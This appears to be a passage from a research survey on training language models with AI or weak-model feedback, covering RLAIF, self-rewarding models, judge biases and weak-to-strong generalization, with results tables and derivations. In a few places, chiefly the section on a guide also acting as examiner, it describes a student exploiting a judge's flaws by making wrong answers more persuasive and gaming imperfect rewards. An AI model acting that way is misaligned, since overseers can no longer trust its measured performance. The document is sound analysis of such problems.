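Training on preferences began with people as the judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Human judges preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Models trained this way also did better than much larger models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Reddit users had written the references and other people judged the summaries, so the model surpassed the people who wrote its examples, but we don't know from this whether it could write better than its judges.

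Ouyang and colleagues later applied the method to many kinds of instructions, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a student with 175 billion. A reward model can therefore be far smaller than the student it trains. This one was trained on people's preferences, though, so its scores reflected human judgements rather than its own.

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), replaced some of the human judgements with a language model's. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), describes the method: the student revised its own answers, then trained on a reward model fitted to a mixture of human and AI preferences. This method outperformed supervised fine-tuning, but because one reward model combined both kinds of preference, the result doesn't show how much the AI judgements contributed.

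### A large judge for a small student

Lee and colleagues used the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2 (PaLM 2 XS) as the student and the large version (PaLM 2 L) as the judge. The judge had been trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. It read two answers, reasoned in writing about their quality, and then assigned probabilities to "1" and "2" as the better answer. Lee and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A reward model the same size as the student learned to predict these probabilities, and the student trained on its scores with a KL penalty. In a parallel run, the reward model learned from human comparisons instead.

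People then ranked answers to about 2,000 prompts across the experiments, with three raters for each prompt. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named student won. The adjusted columns give an estimate of what that share would have been if both answers had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
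| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the student's size, against SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring by a judge of the student's size, against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

AI judgements worked as well as human ones for training models to summarise and to give helpful replies, and better for training them to avoid harmful replies. Raters considered 64% of replies harmless after supervised fine-tuning, 76% after RLHF and 88% after RLAIF.

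Oddly, given these results, the reward models trained on AI judgements predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human judgements. On held-out comparisons of summaries, their accuracy was 74.2%, against 79.3%. They were also less accurate on both dialogue tasks. A reward model's agreement with people is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model trained with it will perform.

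In the runs with PaLM 2 L as the judge, raters never compared the student with its guide, because PaLM 2 L wrote no summaries or replies for them to see. Since it was much larger than the student, it might well have written better ones. The student's 71% shows only that it improved on its starting point. It also beat the human-written reference summaries 79% of the time, but the guide didn't write those either.

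### Judges of the student's own size

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a smaller judge, PaLM 2 XS. It was a poor judge, agreeing with people on 62.7% of comparisons, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position even when the two answers were swapped. The student still beat the model it started from 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% achieved with the large judge.

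Averaging over both orders may explain part of this. If the judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes second, each answer averages 50% across the two orders. The reward model then learns that the answers are about equally good, which weakens the training signal but doesn't favor the worse answer. The useful signal comes from pairs where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

The student and guide in this run were both versions of PaLM 2 XS, but the guide had received general instruction training, while the student had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The 68% figure is relative to the student's starting model, so this run doesn't show whether the student wrote better summaries than its guide could.

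The run that does compare a student with its guide used helpful dialogue and a method called direct RLAIF, which has no separate reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the student wrote before training, so its scores may become less reliable as the student's answers change. In direct RLAIF, the guide instead reads each new answer during training and rates it from 1 to 10. If $P(i\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the guide gives to the rating $i$, the score is

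$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y),$$

which Lee and colleagues rescale to run from −1 to 1. A guide that gives half its probability to 6 and half to 8 produces a score of 7 before rescaling.

For helpful dialogue, the student started as a copy of the guide, so the SFT baseline in the table is the guide itself. Human raters who had no part in training preferred the student's replies to the guide's 66% of the time. Because the guide supplied the whole reward, this is the clearest evidence in the study that a student can surpass its guide by training on the guide's own judgements.

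This result comes from one run, on one task, with a model that is small by current standards. Lee and colleagues did not report a length-adjusted figure for this comparison, but the adjustment reduced the other leads over SFT in helpful dialogue by only two or three points. They also chose each final student from four candidates with the help of another model's verdicts and a look at a dozen examples. Some judgement from outside training therefore affected the selection, but choosing among four candidates is unlikely to produce a 16-point lead by itself.

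The gain is also in how much raters liked the replies on average. It could mean that the student had learned to use what it already knew more consistently or to present it better. The experiment did not test whether the student could answer questions that its guide could not.

On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI judgements after adjusting for length.

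### A model that judges for itself over several rounds

If training also makes a model a better judge, the model can use its improved judgement in another round of training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. To make the grading examples, they had a model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that agreed with those rankings. They call the resulting model $M_1$.

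$M_1$ then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. The highest-scoring answer was paired as the preferred example with the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example, and training on these pairs with DPO produced $M_2$. $M_2$ did the same to produce $M_3$. So $M_1$ is the guide for $M_2$, and $M_2$ is the guide for $M_3$.

GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 256 prompts, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when its two verdicts disagreed. $M_2$ beat $M_1$ in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%. $M_3$ beat $M_2$ in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. Each student appeared to have clearly surpassed its guide.

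Three of the researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They compared each model with a baseline fine-tuned on the human-written answers alone, and the later models won by larger margins. GPT-4 rated the baseline and $M_1$ about equally good, so the human comparison also supports the claim that $M_2$ surpassed $M_1$. But 50 prompts is a small sample, and the judges had an interest in the result.

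Tests with fixed answers give a different picture.

| Test | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| General knowledge and academic subjects (MMLU) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| Trivia (Natural Questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

Three of the four scores fell in both rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their prompts had little to do with these tests, and compare the drops with those Ouyang and colleagues saw after RLHF. That may be right, but the students surpassed their guides at writing answers a judge likes, not at answering questions correctly. The students' win rates on mathematics and logical reasoning prompts also did not improve. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it knows.

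The model's judging improved slightly. $M_1$ ranked pairs of answers as people did 78.7% of the time, $M_2$ 80.4% and $M_3$ 81.7%. The test set had only 541 prompts, so either increase could be noise, though the total rise of three points is less likely to be. Most of the model's skill as a judge came from people, since its agreement with them was only 65.1% before it trained on the human grading examples.

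The wording of the grading instructions mattered still more. Yuan and colleagues' rubric adds one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. When they replaced it with a rubric in which the model chose among five descriptions of quality, the baseline's agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. The people who write the rubric therefore help determine the reward, even if a model gives every score.

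Other outside contributions came from a separate chat model, which wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, which compared successive versions of the student to decide when each round of training should stop. Yuan and colleagues ran only three models in sequence and expect the improvement to level off. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, which suggests that the improvement would level off soon.

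Later work has tried to extend the method to mathematics, where *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly. It has the model judge single reasoning steps instead of whole answers. Some researchers also have the model judge its own judgements, although *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most self-rewarding methods still aim to improve the answers and not the judge. Model judges have also become routine outside this line of research, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modelling and filtering synthetic data among their uses.

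### Would the guide's own answers have worked better?

Gains from AI judgements are usually measured against supervised fine-tuning. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that this comparison was often unfair. Developers of open models commonly fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the judge. The second stage therefore changed both the guiding model and the kind of training, and either could have produced the gain.

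To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues trained several base models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the usual procedure, the student imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer by GPT-3.5 with one by the student, and the student trained on those preferences with DPO. In the alternative, the student imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They repeated the experiment with Claude in GPT-4's place.

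The experiments scored each student on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed reference model, here an instruction-tuned GPT-3. Training on preferences often raised the win rate of students that had imitated GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points. But students that imitated the stronger model's answers did as well or better, whichever base model they started from. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the judgements, training on the judgements added little or nothing.

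This result is stronger because the test favored the students trained on preferences. The same model, with the same instructions, both supplied those preferences and graded the test. Even so, students trained directly on its preferences did no better than students trained to copy its answers.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulated problem that has 100 possible answers. The guide's answers are around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's are around the 40th. A student that copies the guide ends up near the 80th percentile. A student that learns from the guide's preferences between the student's own answers improves but stays well below that level, because those comparisons rarely include an excellent answer.

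The formula for the best student shows how this happens. Suppose the guide always writes answers of quality 0.8, while the student writes them 1% of the time and otherwise writes answers of quality 0.6. With a perfect reward and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx 7.4$, which raises its probability from 1% to about 7%. Copying the guide would raise it to 100%. Preference training with $\beta=0.02$ would also raise it above 99%, but Sharma and colleagues point out that real rewards are imperfect and that a student with such a small penalty can exploit their flaws.

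The student's base model also matters. Llama 7B scored 45.0% after training on preferences between its own answers and 47.6% after training on preferences between answers by Mistral 7B, a better model. Mistral 7B scored about 70% with either set of preferences. So comparisons between better answers improved the weaker model only slightly.

The critique shows that the gains of open models over their fine-tuned versions mostly reflected the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than the value of AI judgements. It also refutes the assumption that a strong guide's judgements are automatically more useful to a weak student than the guide's answers. Comparing two long answers can even take a language model more computation than writing one.

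This doesn't refute the claim that a student can surpass its guide. Every student in these experiments started well below GPT-4 and Claude, and nobody compared the finished students with them. A student that much weaker than its guide can improve by copying the guide's answers. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the guide was the student's own starting model, so a student that copied its answers perfectly wouldn't change. The student had no better examples to copy, so the 66% win rate in that experiment can't have come from them.

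Training on human preferences is also largely unaffected. People asked to write thousands of example answers may not do their best, or may not know enough to write good ones, but they may still recognise a better answer when they see it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why RLHF does improve on imitating human answers. A language model writes at its usual standard every time, so its answers are less likely to be worse than the ones it would prefer.

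The critique also covers only one way of using preferences, since Sharma and colleagues trained with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found that fitting a reward model to the same comparisons, then using it to score fresh answers from the student, led to better writing. That procedure might have narrowed or closed the gap in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Sharma and colleagues themselves expect AI judgements to become more useful when the comparisons include enough good answers and the judgements are accurate.

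### When the student already acts better than its guide

*Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, in which the guide performed the tasks far worse than the student. The tasks were to follow instructions in a simulated kitchen (ALFWorld), in simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and on street photographs (Touchdown). The student, a language model with 770 million parameters, first learned from demonstrations. The guide was GPT-4, which received text descriptions of what was happening.

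Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4 in two ways. In one, GPT-4 proposed the next action at points the student had reached, and the student learned to copy these proposals. In the other, GPT-4 read a record of 20 of the student's steps and listed those that had helped. A small feedback model learned to predict these verdicts, and the student then trained on those of its own actions that the feedback model approved. This is filtered imitation, not reinforcement learning, but GPT-4's judgements determine what the student learns from, as a reward would. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed in environments the student had not trained on.

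| | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 acting alone, without examples | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Student after demonstrations | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Student after also copying GPT-4's actions | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Student after training on GPT-4's judgements | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after two rounds of practice in the test environments | 76.5 | 50.4 | 63.5 |

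The simulators, not GPT-4, decided whether a task was complete. The student was far ahead of GPT-4 before the experiment began, so its final lead is not evidence that the training let it surpass its guide. The useful result is that GPT-4's judgements improved the student on all three tasks, while copying GPT-4's actions made it worse on two. In the last row, the student practised in the test environments with verdicts from the feedback model and no further help from GPT-4.

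These results are the opposite of Sharma and colleagues', but the two are compatible. Imitating the guide helps a student that is weaker than the guide and holds back one that is stronger. The guide's judgements can help either student, as long as they favor the student's better outputs.

Two things qualify this result. First, Zhong and colleagues allowed both methods the same amount of GPT-4 output, and a short list of helpful steps covers more of the student's behaviour than proposed actions of the same length. Second, the records GPT-4 saw included what had happened after each action, so part of the information behind its verdicts came from the simulator. A guide that judges an essay or a summary does not get that information.

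### When the guide is also the examiner

The human raters and simulators in these experiments were independent of the guide. Researchers more often use a model as the examiner because it is inexpensive. Model examiners tend to prefer longer answers and answers like their own, and these known biases can make the trained model seem to have improved when it hasn't.

The self-rewarding models illustrate the problem of length. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one by GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for $M_1$ to 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. The average answer also grew, from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. $M_3$ scored higher than Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%), although it was slightly worse than $M_1$ at school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the result.

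People have the same bias. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters after supervised fine-tuning and 164 after RLAIF. They fitted a curve that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. This lowered the RLAIF student's win rate from 71% to 59%, removing more than half of its lead over 50%. The adjustment could be too large, because a longer summary may have won by including something important.

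Newer judges are harder to mislead in this way, but not immune. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges by adding harmless padding to answers, and measured a bias of 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. The best MiniMax judge still changed at least 11% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge kept its verdict 98% of the time on an established verbosity test, but only 86% on a new one.

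Self-preference is a more serious problem when the guide is also the examiner, because training on the guide's judgments teaches the student to write what the guide likes. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites earlier findings that judges favor their own answers and those of models from the same family. It improved its grading by taking the lowest score from a panel of different models. A panel helps little if its members make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using five Qwen3-1.7B votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

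A calculation shows how an apparent win can arise. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share of answers the judge accepts is then, on average,

$$\hat p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this equals $\theta$ for every $\theta$ only if the judge is perfect. Otherwise, it is too high when $\theta$ is below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$ and too low when $\theta$ is above it.

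Suppose the guide answers half of all questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. It then scores its own answers at 50%, which happens to match its true accuracy. Now suppose that training on the guide's judgments leaves the student's true accuracy at 50% but makes its wrong answers more persuasive, so that the guide accepts 40% of them. The student then scores 60% and appears to have surpassed its guide by ten points, although the two are equally accurate.

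Researchers can correct for a judge's errors by checking a sample of its verdicts against true answers and solving the equation for $\theta$:

$$\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

In the example, correcting the student's 60% with error rates measured on the guide's answers would raise it to 67%, widening the false lead. Using error rates measured on the student's own answers would give the correct 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that, in real comparisons too, shared error rates could exaggerate the difference between two models. A method that measured error rates separately for each model was the most reliable. Some uncorrected comparisons were right, but only because the judge's errors on the two models happened to cancel. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluations still treat the judge's verdicts as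 the truth or apply rough fixes.

A correction of this kind needs true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels required by more than half.

A student that is right 90% of the time shows why. A judge with the same accuracy might reject all the student's wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and mistakenly reject another 10% that are right. Half of its rejections are then errors. Even if this judge marks an unlimited number of answers, combining its verdicts with 1,000 true labels gives only the precision of 1,800 true labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

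If a student has surpassed its guide, the guide is likely to be a judge of this kind. It may still have been good enough to train the student, since training only requires that the guide tend to favor better answers. To establish that the student is now better, and by how much, researchers need human raters, answer keys or some other test that doesn't depend on the guide.

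## The argument that the student already knows more than its guide

Filtering works only if the guide can recognise better answers than the student usually writes. Another argument is that even a poor guide may be enough, because feedback only has to pick out an ability the student already has, not teach it a new one. A large student learns a great deal in pretraining but leaves much of it unused, because predicting the next word of a mediocre forum post doesn't require the best answer the student could give.

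Suppose pretraining has left a student with eight rules for answering a set of yes-or-no questions, and one of the rules is always right. The guide labels 1,000 questions and gets 60% of them right, with random errors. The correct rule then matches about 600 labels, and a rule unrelated to the truth matches about 500. Chance typically shifts each count by about 16, so the student can easily identify the correct rule. It then uses that rule to answer every question correctly.

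The argument fails if one of the eight rules is "answer as the guide would". That rule matches all 1,000 labels, so training selects it and the student copies the guide's errors. Whether a student surpasses a weak guide therefore depends on which rules pretraining has made easy to find.

### Strong students with weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used small models as stand-ins for the people. The paper's title is now the name for a stronger student outperforming the weaker guide whose labels trained it.

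For each task they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, which made it the guide. The guide labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{guide's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{guide's accuracy}}.$$

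If the guide scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 50%. Any value above zero means the student has surpassed its guide. The student was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward, on text from the datasets and labels from the guide.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak guides, often above 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence |
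| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near zero with the smallest guides, above 40% when guide and student were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling (predict which chat reply people prefer) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning on text without preference labels |

The confidence term trains the student towards a target that, in the usual version, is half the guide's label and half the student's own prediction after rounding to yes or no. If the guide gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, the target is $0.5\times0.4+0.5\times1=0.7$, so the student can keep its answer of "yes". The term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest guide and the largest student, but it made results slightly worse when the student was not much larger than the guide.

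Reward modelling, the setting most relevant to reinforcement learning, had the weakest results. Overfitting explains only part of this. When the student was much larger than its guide, its accuracy began to fall before it had seen all the training data once, as it started to fit the guide's errors. But stopping training at the best point, which required correct labels to identify, raised the PGR by only about 5 percentage points. Training through a chain of models didn't help.

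A more likely reason is that the student has no ready-made concept of the task. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work when the task is already salient to the student, meaning that the student learned to represent it clearly in pretraining. On many of the seven language tasks they checked, their largest models did about as well with five examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so drawing out the ability took little training. The student may represent the preferences of ChatGPT's raters less clearly. The gain from extra fine-tuning without labels fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

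Burns and colleagues, who tested models from 2023, also give reasons why their setting may be too easy. The pretraining data contained human-level work on these tasks, but the training data of a model more capable than people would not contain examples of superhuman work. Such a model would also have learned human errors very well from its training data, so it could copy a human guide's errors more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2-level errors.

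### Later tests and changed preferences

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the design with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. The models are old for a 2026 paper, and one of the guides is GPT-2, from 2019. The figures below are percentages of correct answers with GPT-2 as the guide.

| | Science questions (SciQ) | Reading questions (BoolQ) | Commonsense questions (CosmosQA) |
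|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 64.70 | 64.91 | 67.17 |
| Student, guide's labels | 77.90 | 65.89 | 71.99 |
| Student, with the confidence term | 82.20 | 62.22 | 73.37 |
| Student, partly its own labels | 83.30 | 68.64 | 75.11 |
| Ceiling | 93.40 | 89.91 | 89.72 |

The student surpassed its guide on all three tasks with plain fine-tuning, but by only one point on BoolQ. Adding the confidence term lowered its BoolQ score below the guide's.

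The method in the fourth row uses the student's own answer wherever a classifier gives at least an 80% chance that the student knows it. For other questions, it uses the guide's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. Using the student's answers helped, which supports the claim that it knew more than GPT-2. However, the classifier had learned from an answer key for another dataset, so some of the help came from outside the guide.

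In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) returned to reward models and tested whether a student's gains hold when people's preferences change. They used Llama and Qwen3 guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained guide and student on one collection of comparisons, then tested both on others with different prompts, writing styles and standards of judgement. The table shows accuracy after training on HelpSteer3, a collection about helpfulness.

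| Test collection | Llama guide | Llama student | Qwen guide | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 75.74 | 75.74 | 72.68 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.89 | 68.69 | 67.42 | 67.59 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 52.96 | 54.42 | 59.43 | 59.39 |

The Qwen student scored three points below its guide on the collection it had trained on. Across all twelve pairings of model family and training collection, the plain student scored below its guide on its training collection three times, always with Qwen. So in reward modelling, students often surpass their guides, but they don't always do so, even on the collection they trained on.

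Le and colleagues emphasise how badly the students transferred to unfamiliar collections, where they scored 6.37 points lower on average than a model of the same size trained on correct labels for those collections. But 5.22 of those points would have remained if the students had trained on correct labels for the original collection, so the weak guide was responsible for only 1.15. The guides transferred badly too, and the plain student still scored higher than its guide in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar collections.

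PGR is a poor measure for such small differences. One student trained with the confidence term beat its guide by just 1.23 points but has a PGR of 1,537.5%, because the guide was only 0.08 points below the ceiling. The same student did worse than its guide on another collection.

Le and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the student's internal representations away from their pretrained state. This reduced the drop in performance on unfamiliar collections caused by the weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. If the useful knowledge comes from pretraining, protecting it should help, and it did. A penalty 100 times stronger did worse because it kept the student from changing enough to learn the task.

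A harder test is to have the guide label data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the guide, an image classifier, on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up less accurate than the guide. The guide's errors on unfamiliar data may follow a pattern that the student can learn.

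### Errors the student cannot fit

One explanation for why a student can do better than its guide is that it fails to reproduce the guide's labels exactly, even though it is trained to do so. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) formalized this for numerical predictions scored by squared error. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) describe their result in *From Linear to Nonlinear* as linking the student's gain to its misfit, the amount by which it disagrees with its guide.

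Let $r^*$ be the true scores of a set of answers, $r_g$ the guide's scores and $r_s$ the student's. Write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two sets of scores. The misfit inequality is then

$$\|r_s-r^*\|^2\ \le\ \|r_g-r^*\|^2-\|r_s-r_g\|^2.$$

The student's error is at most the guide's error minus the misfit if three conditions hold. The student must be able to represent the true scores. The set of scores it can represent must be convex, meaning that any blend of two members is also a member. And training must find the member of that set closest to the guide's scores.

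The proof is a piece of geometry. Expanding the guide's error gives

$$\|r_g-r^*\|^2=\|r_g-r_s\|^2+\|r_s-r^*\|^2+2\langle r_g-r_s,\ r_s-r^*\rangle,$$

where the brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. If the last term were negative, moving the student's scores slightly towards the true ones would bring them closer to the guide's. Convexity allows that move, but the student's scores are already as close as they can be. So the last term is zero or positive, and dropping it gives the inequality.

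For example, suppose the student's representation treats answers A and B as equivalent, and C and D as equivalent, so it must give both answers in each pair the same score.

| Answer | True score | Guide's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The student does best by averaging the guide's scores within each pair. The guide's average squared error is 0.13, and the misfit and the student's error are both 0.065. The student ranks B above C, which the guide could not distinguish.

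If the guide instead gives 0.4 to both A and B and 0.6 to both C and D, the student can fit these scores exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the student copies a ranking that is completely wrong. Misfit removes only the errors that the student's concepts can't represent.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the inequality, under further assumptions, to losses that compare probability distributions, which are closer to the losses used to train language models. The paper's bounds for classification also depend on the guide's calibration, or how well the guide's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

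These conditions are hard for a real language model to meet. If all of a network's weights can change, the functions it can represent don't form a convex set, and a large enough network can fit almost any labels given enough training. Burns and colleagues accept that, with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate the guide perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In their experiments, though, larger students agreed less with the guide's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. With limited fine-tuning, the result depends on which patterns the student learns quickly.

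Oh and colleagues analyse this race in a simple image classifier. In a set of 100 animal pictures, 60 might show only a face, 30 a face and a tail, and 10 only a tail. The guide can recognise faces but not tails, so it labels the first 90 pictures correctly and guesses on the other 10, for an accuracy of 95%. The student can learn both features. Because the 30 pictures that show both are labelled correctly, it can learn from them which tail belongs to which animal. It can then classify the tail-only pictures, on which the guide could only guess.

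They prove that, with abundant data, such a student can reach almost perfect accuracy on new examples while still disagreeing with some of the labels it trained on. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label lowered its accuracy to about the guide's. The proof also requires enough examples with both features. If faces and tails never appeared together, the guide's labels would contain no information about tails.

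### Recovering a preference from what the student knows

Oh and colleagues start with an untrained student, so their analysis leaves out pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026) focus on pretraining in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a reward model as the student.

In the argument's setup, each prompt and answer is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. The true reward is a sum of separate preferences, each of which depends on the point's position along one direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a smaller space of $s$ dimensions without identifying the direction itself. The guide is a small network that has learned one of these preferences. It scores examples drawn almost entirely from the smaller space. These examples stand for answers the student would write on the corresponding task, and the student trains on a transformed version of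 their scores.

The student finds the right direction after roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, however large $d$ is. If $s$ is 100, that is 1,000 examples. First training the guide on true scores could take far more. For a preference that is moderately hard to detect, the paper's formula gives about $d^{2}s$ examples, or ten billion when $s$ is 100 and $d$ is 10,000. This is a more realistic version of the eight-rules example, since the guide's scores only have to locate a direction within a region the student already knows.

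In the theorem, the student's advantage over its guide is that it keeps its other preferences, provided it devotes enough of its network to them, while the guide has learned only one. The theorem does not show that the student becomes more accurate than its guide at that one preference. The guide's own errors limit the theorem's guarantee on the accuracy of the student's direction. Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the same preference, with inputs from the whole space, can overwrite preferences whose directions are similar. They checked the theory on synthetic data, not on language models.

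### Errors that cancel

A student can also improve on its guides by combining several of them. If three guides each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and make independent errors, a majority is right with probability

$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648.$$

If 101 guides were each right 60% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. If all the guides make the same errors, the majority vote is still right only 60% of the time, however many guides there are.

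The chess models in *Transcendence* improved in this way, because low-temperature sampling favored the moves that many players agreed on. These models learned by imitation, without a reward, so their improvement isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with three guides that differed only in the random seed used to train them. In each case below, the guides labelled data unlike their training data. The figures for images and reviews are percentages of correct answers, and those for replies are win rates according to GPT-4o.

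| Task | One guide alone | Student, one guide | Student, average of three | Student, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, three datasets | 45.64 | 46.78 | 49.70 | 51.54 |
| Product reviews (Llama) | 68.17 | 68.60 | 68.45 | 71.14 |
| Harmless replies | 59.82 | 61.38 | 62.73 | 64.04 |
| Human-like replies | 57.50 | 67.86 | 68.09 | 70.37 |

Averaging three guides helped with images but made almost no difference for reviews or human-like replies. Guides with the same architecture and training data probably share most of their errors. For the results in the last column, the student started with examples on which all three guides agreed, then adjusted each guide's weight as it trained. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best guide, without seeing correct labels. So the gain in that column comes partly from finding the best guide, not just from errors cancelling.

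### Small models as labelers

The two rows about replies in that table come from preference training. A guide with 0.5 billion parameters chose between pairs of replies from a dataset, and a student with 7 billion parameters was trained on the guide's choices with DPO. For harmless replies, the guide had learned only from comparisons about helpfulness. Tao and Li (2024) also proposed using a small language model as the labeler for a larger one.

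The student wrote better replies than its guide, according to GPT-4o, which took no part in the training. But the student is 14 times larger than the guide and might have written better replies without any training. The more useful comparison is with the same student trained on correct preferences, which scored 66.98% for harmless replies and 83.00% for human-like ones. When trained on one guide's labels, the student closed about 22% and 41% of the gap between the guide's scores and those, respectively. So a guide this small can supply useful preferences, but they are a poor substitute for correct ones.

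### Learning from the difference between two poor answers

In preference training, the answers themselves may come from weak models. Geng and colleagues (2025) proposed the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a student can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. Copying either answer would make the student worse, so any improvement has to come from the difference between the two answers.

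Suppose the only thing that matters about an answer is how many steps of a calculation it checks, and the student's behavior depends on a single adjustable tendency to check. At first the student writes answers with 0, 1, 2 or 3 checks in the proportions shown. It then trains on a pair of answers, where one with a single check is preferred to one with none, until its odds of writing the first rather than the second have doubled.

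| Checks in the answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
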